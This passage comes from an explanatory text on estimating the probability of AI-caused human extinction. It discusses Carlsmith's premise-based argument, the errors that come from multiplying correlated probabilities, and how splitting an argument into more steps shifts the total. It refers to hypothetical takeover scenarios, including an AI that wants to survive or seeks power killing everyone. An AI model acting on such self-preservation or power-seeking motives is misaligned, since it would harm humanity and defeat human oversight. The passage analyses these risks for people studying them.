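How much the total falls also depends on why the drone scenario fails. If drones can't find people in cellars, the risk from other weapons is largely unchanged. But if machines can't run without people, an AI that wanted to survive would have little reason to kill everyone by any method. If 4 of the 5 percentage points came from scenarios in which machines must run without people, showing that they never could would lower the total to 1 percent.

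### Why the products can mislead

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if each one takes account of everything before it, and Carlsmith warns that people find this hard to do. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI becomes so capable that command, reach and independence each have an 80 percent chance of being true. Otherwise each has a 5 percent chance. Averaged over both cases, each claim has a 12.5 percent chance, and multiplying three of those gives about 0.2 percent. The correct answer is

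0.10 × 0.80³ + 0.90 × 0.05³ ≈ 5.1 percent

which is 26 times higher. Nearly all of the risk comes from the case where AI is extremely capable, and someone who guesses the three probabilities separately will miss it.

The number of steps in an argument also affects the estimate. Someone reluctant to be more than 90 percent sure of anything will give a four-step argument a 66 percent chance. If a critic splits each step into three, the same person will give it 28 percent, even though the facts haven't changed. As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits that this is weak reassurance, since he was already used to thinking about the original six premises. Using fewer steps is also risky, because a single vague premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong.

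Finally, multiplying the premises' probabilities together covers only the cases in which every premise is true. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could exterminate humanity without being able to run an economy afterwards, so a calculation that required long-term independence would leave out that scenario. Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that didn't fit his premises. He did not include cases where an obedient AI gives the wrong people power, so the total risk from AI would be higher even if his 5 percent were right.
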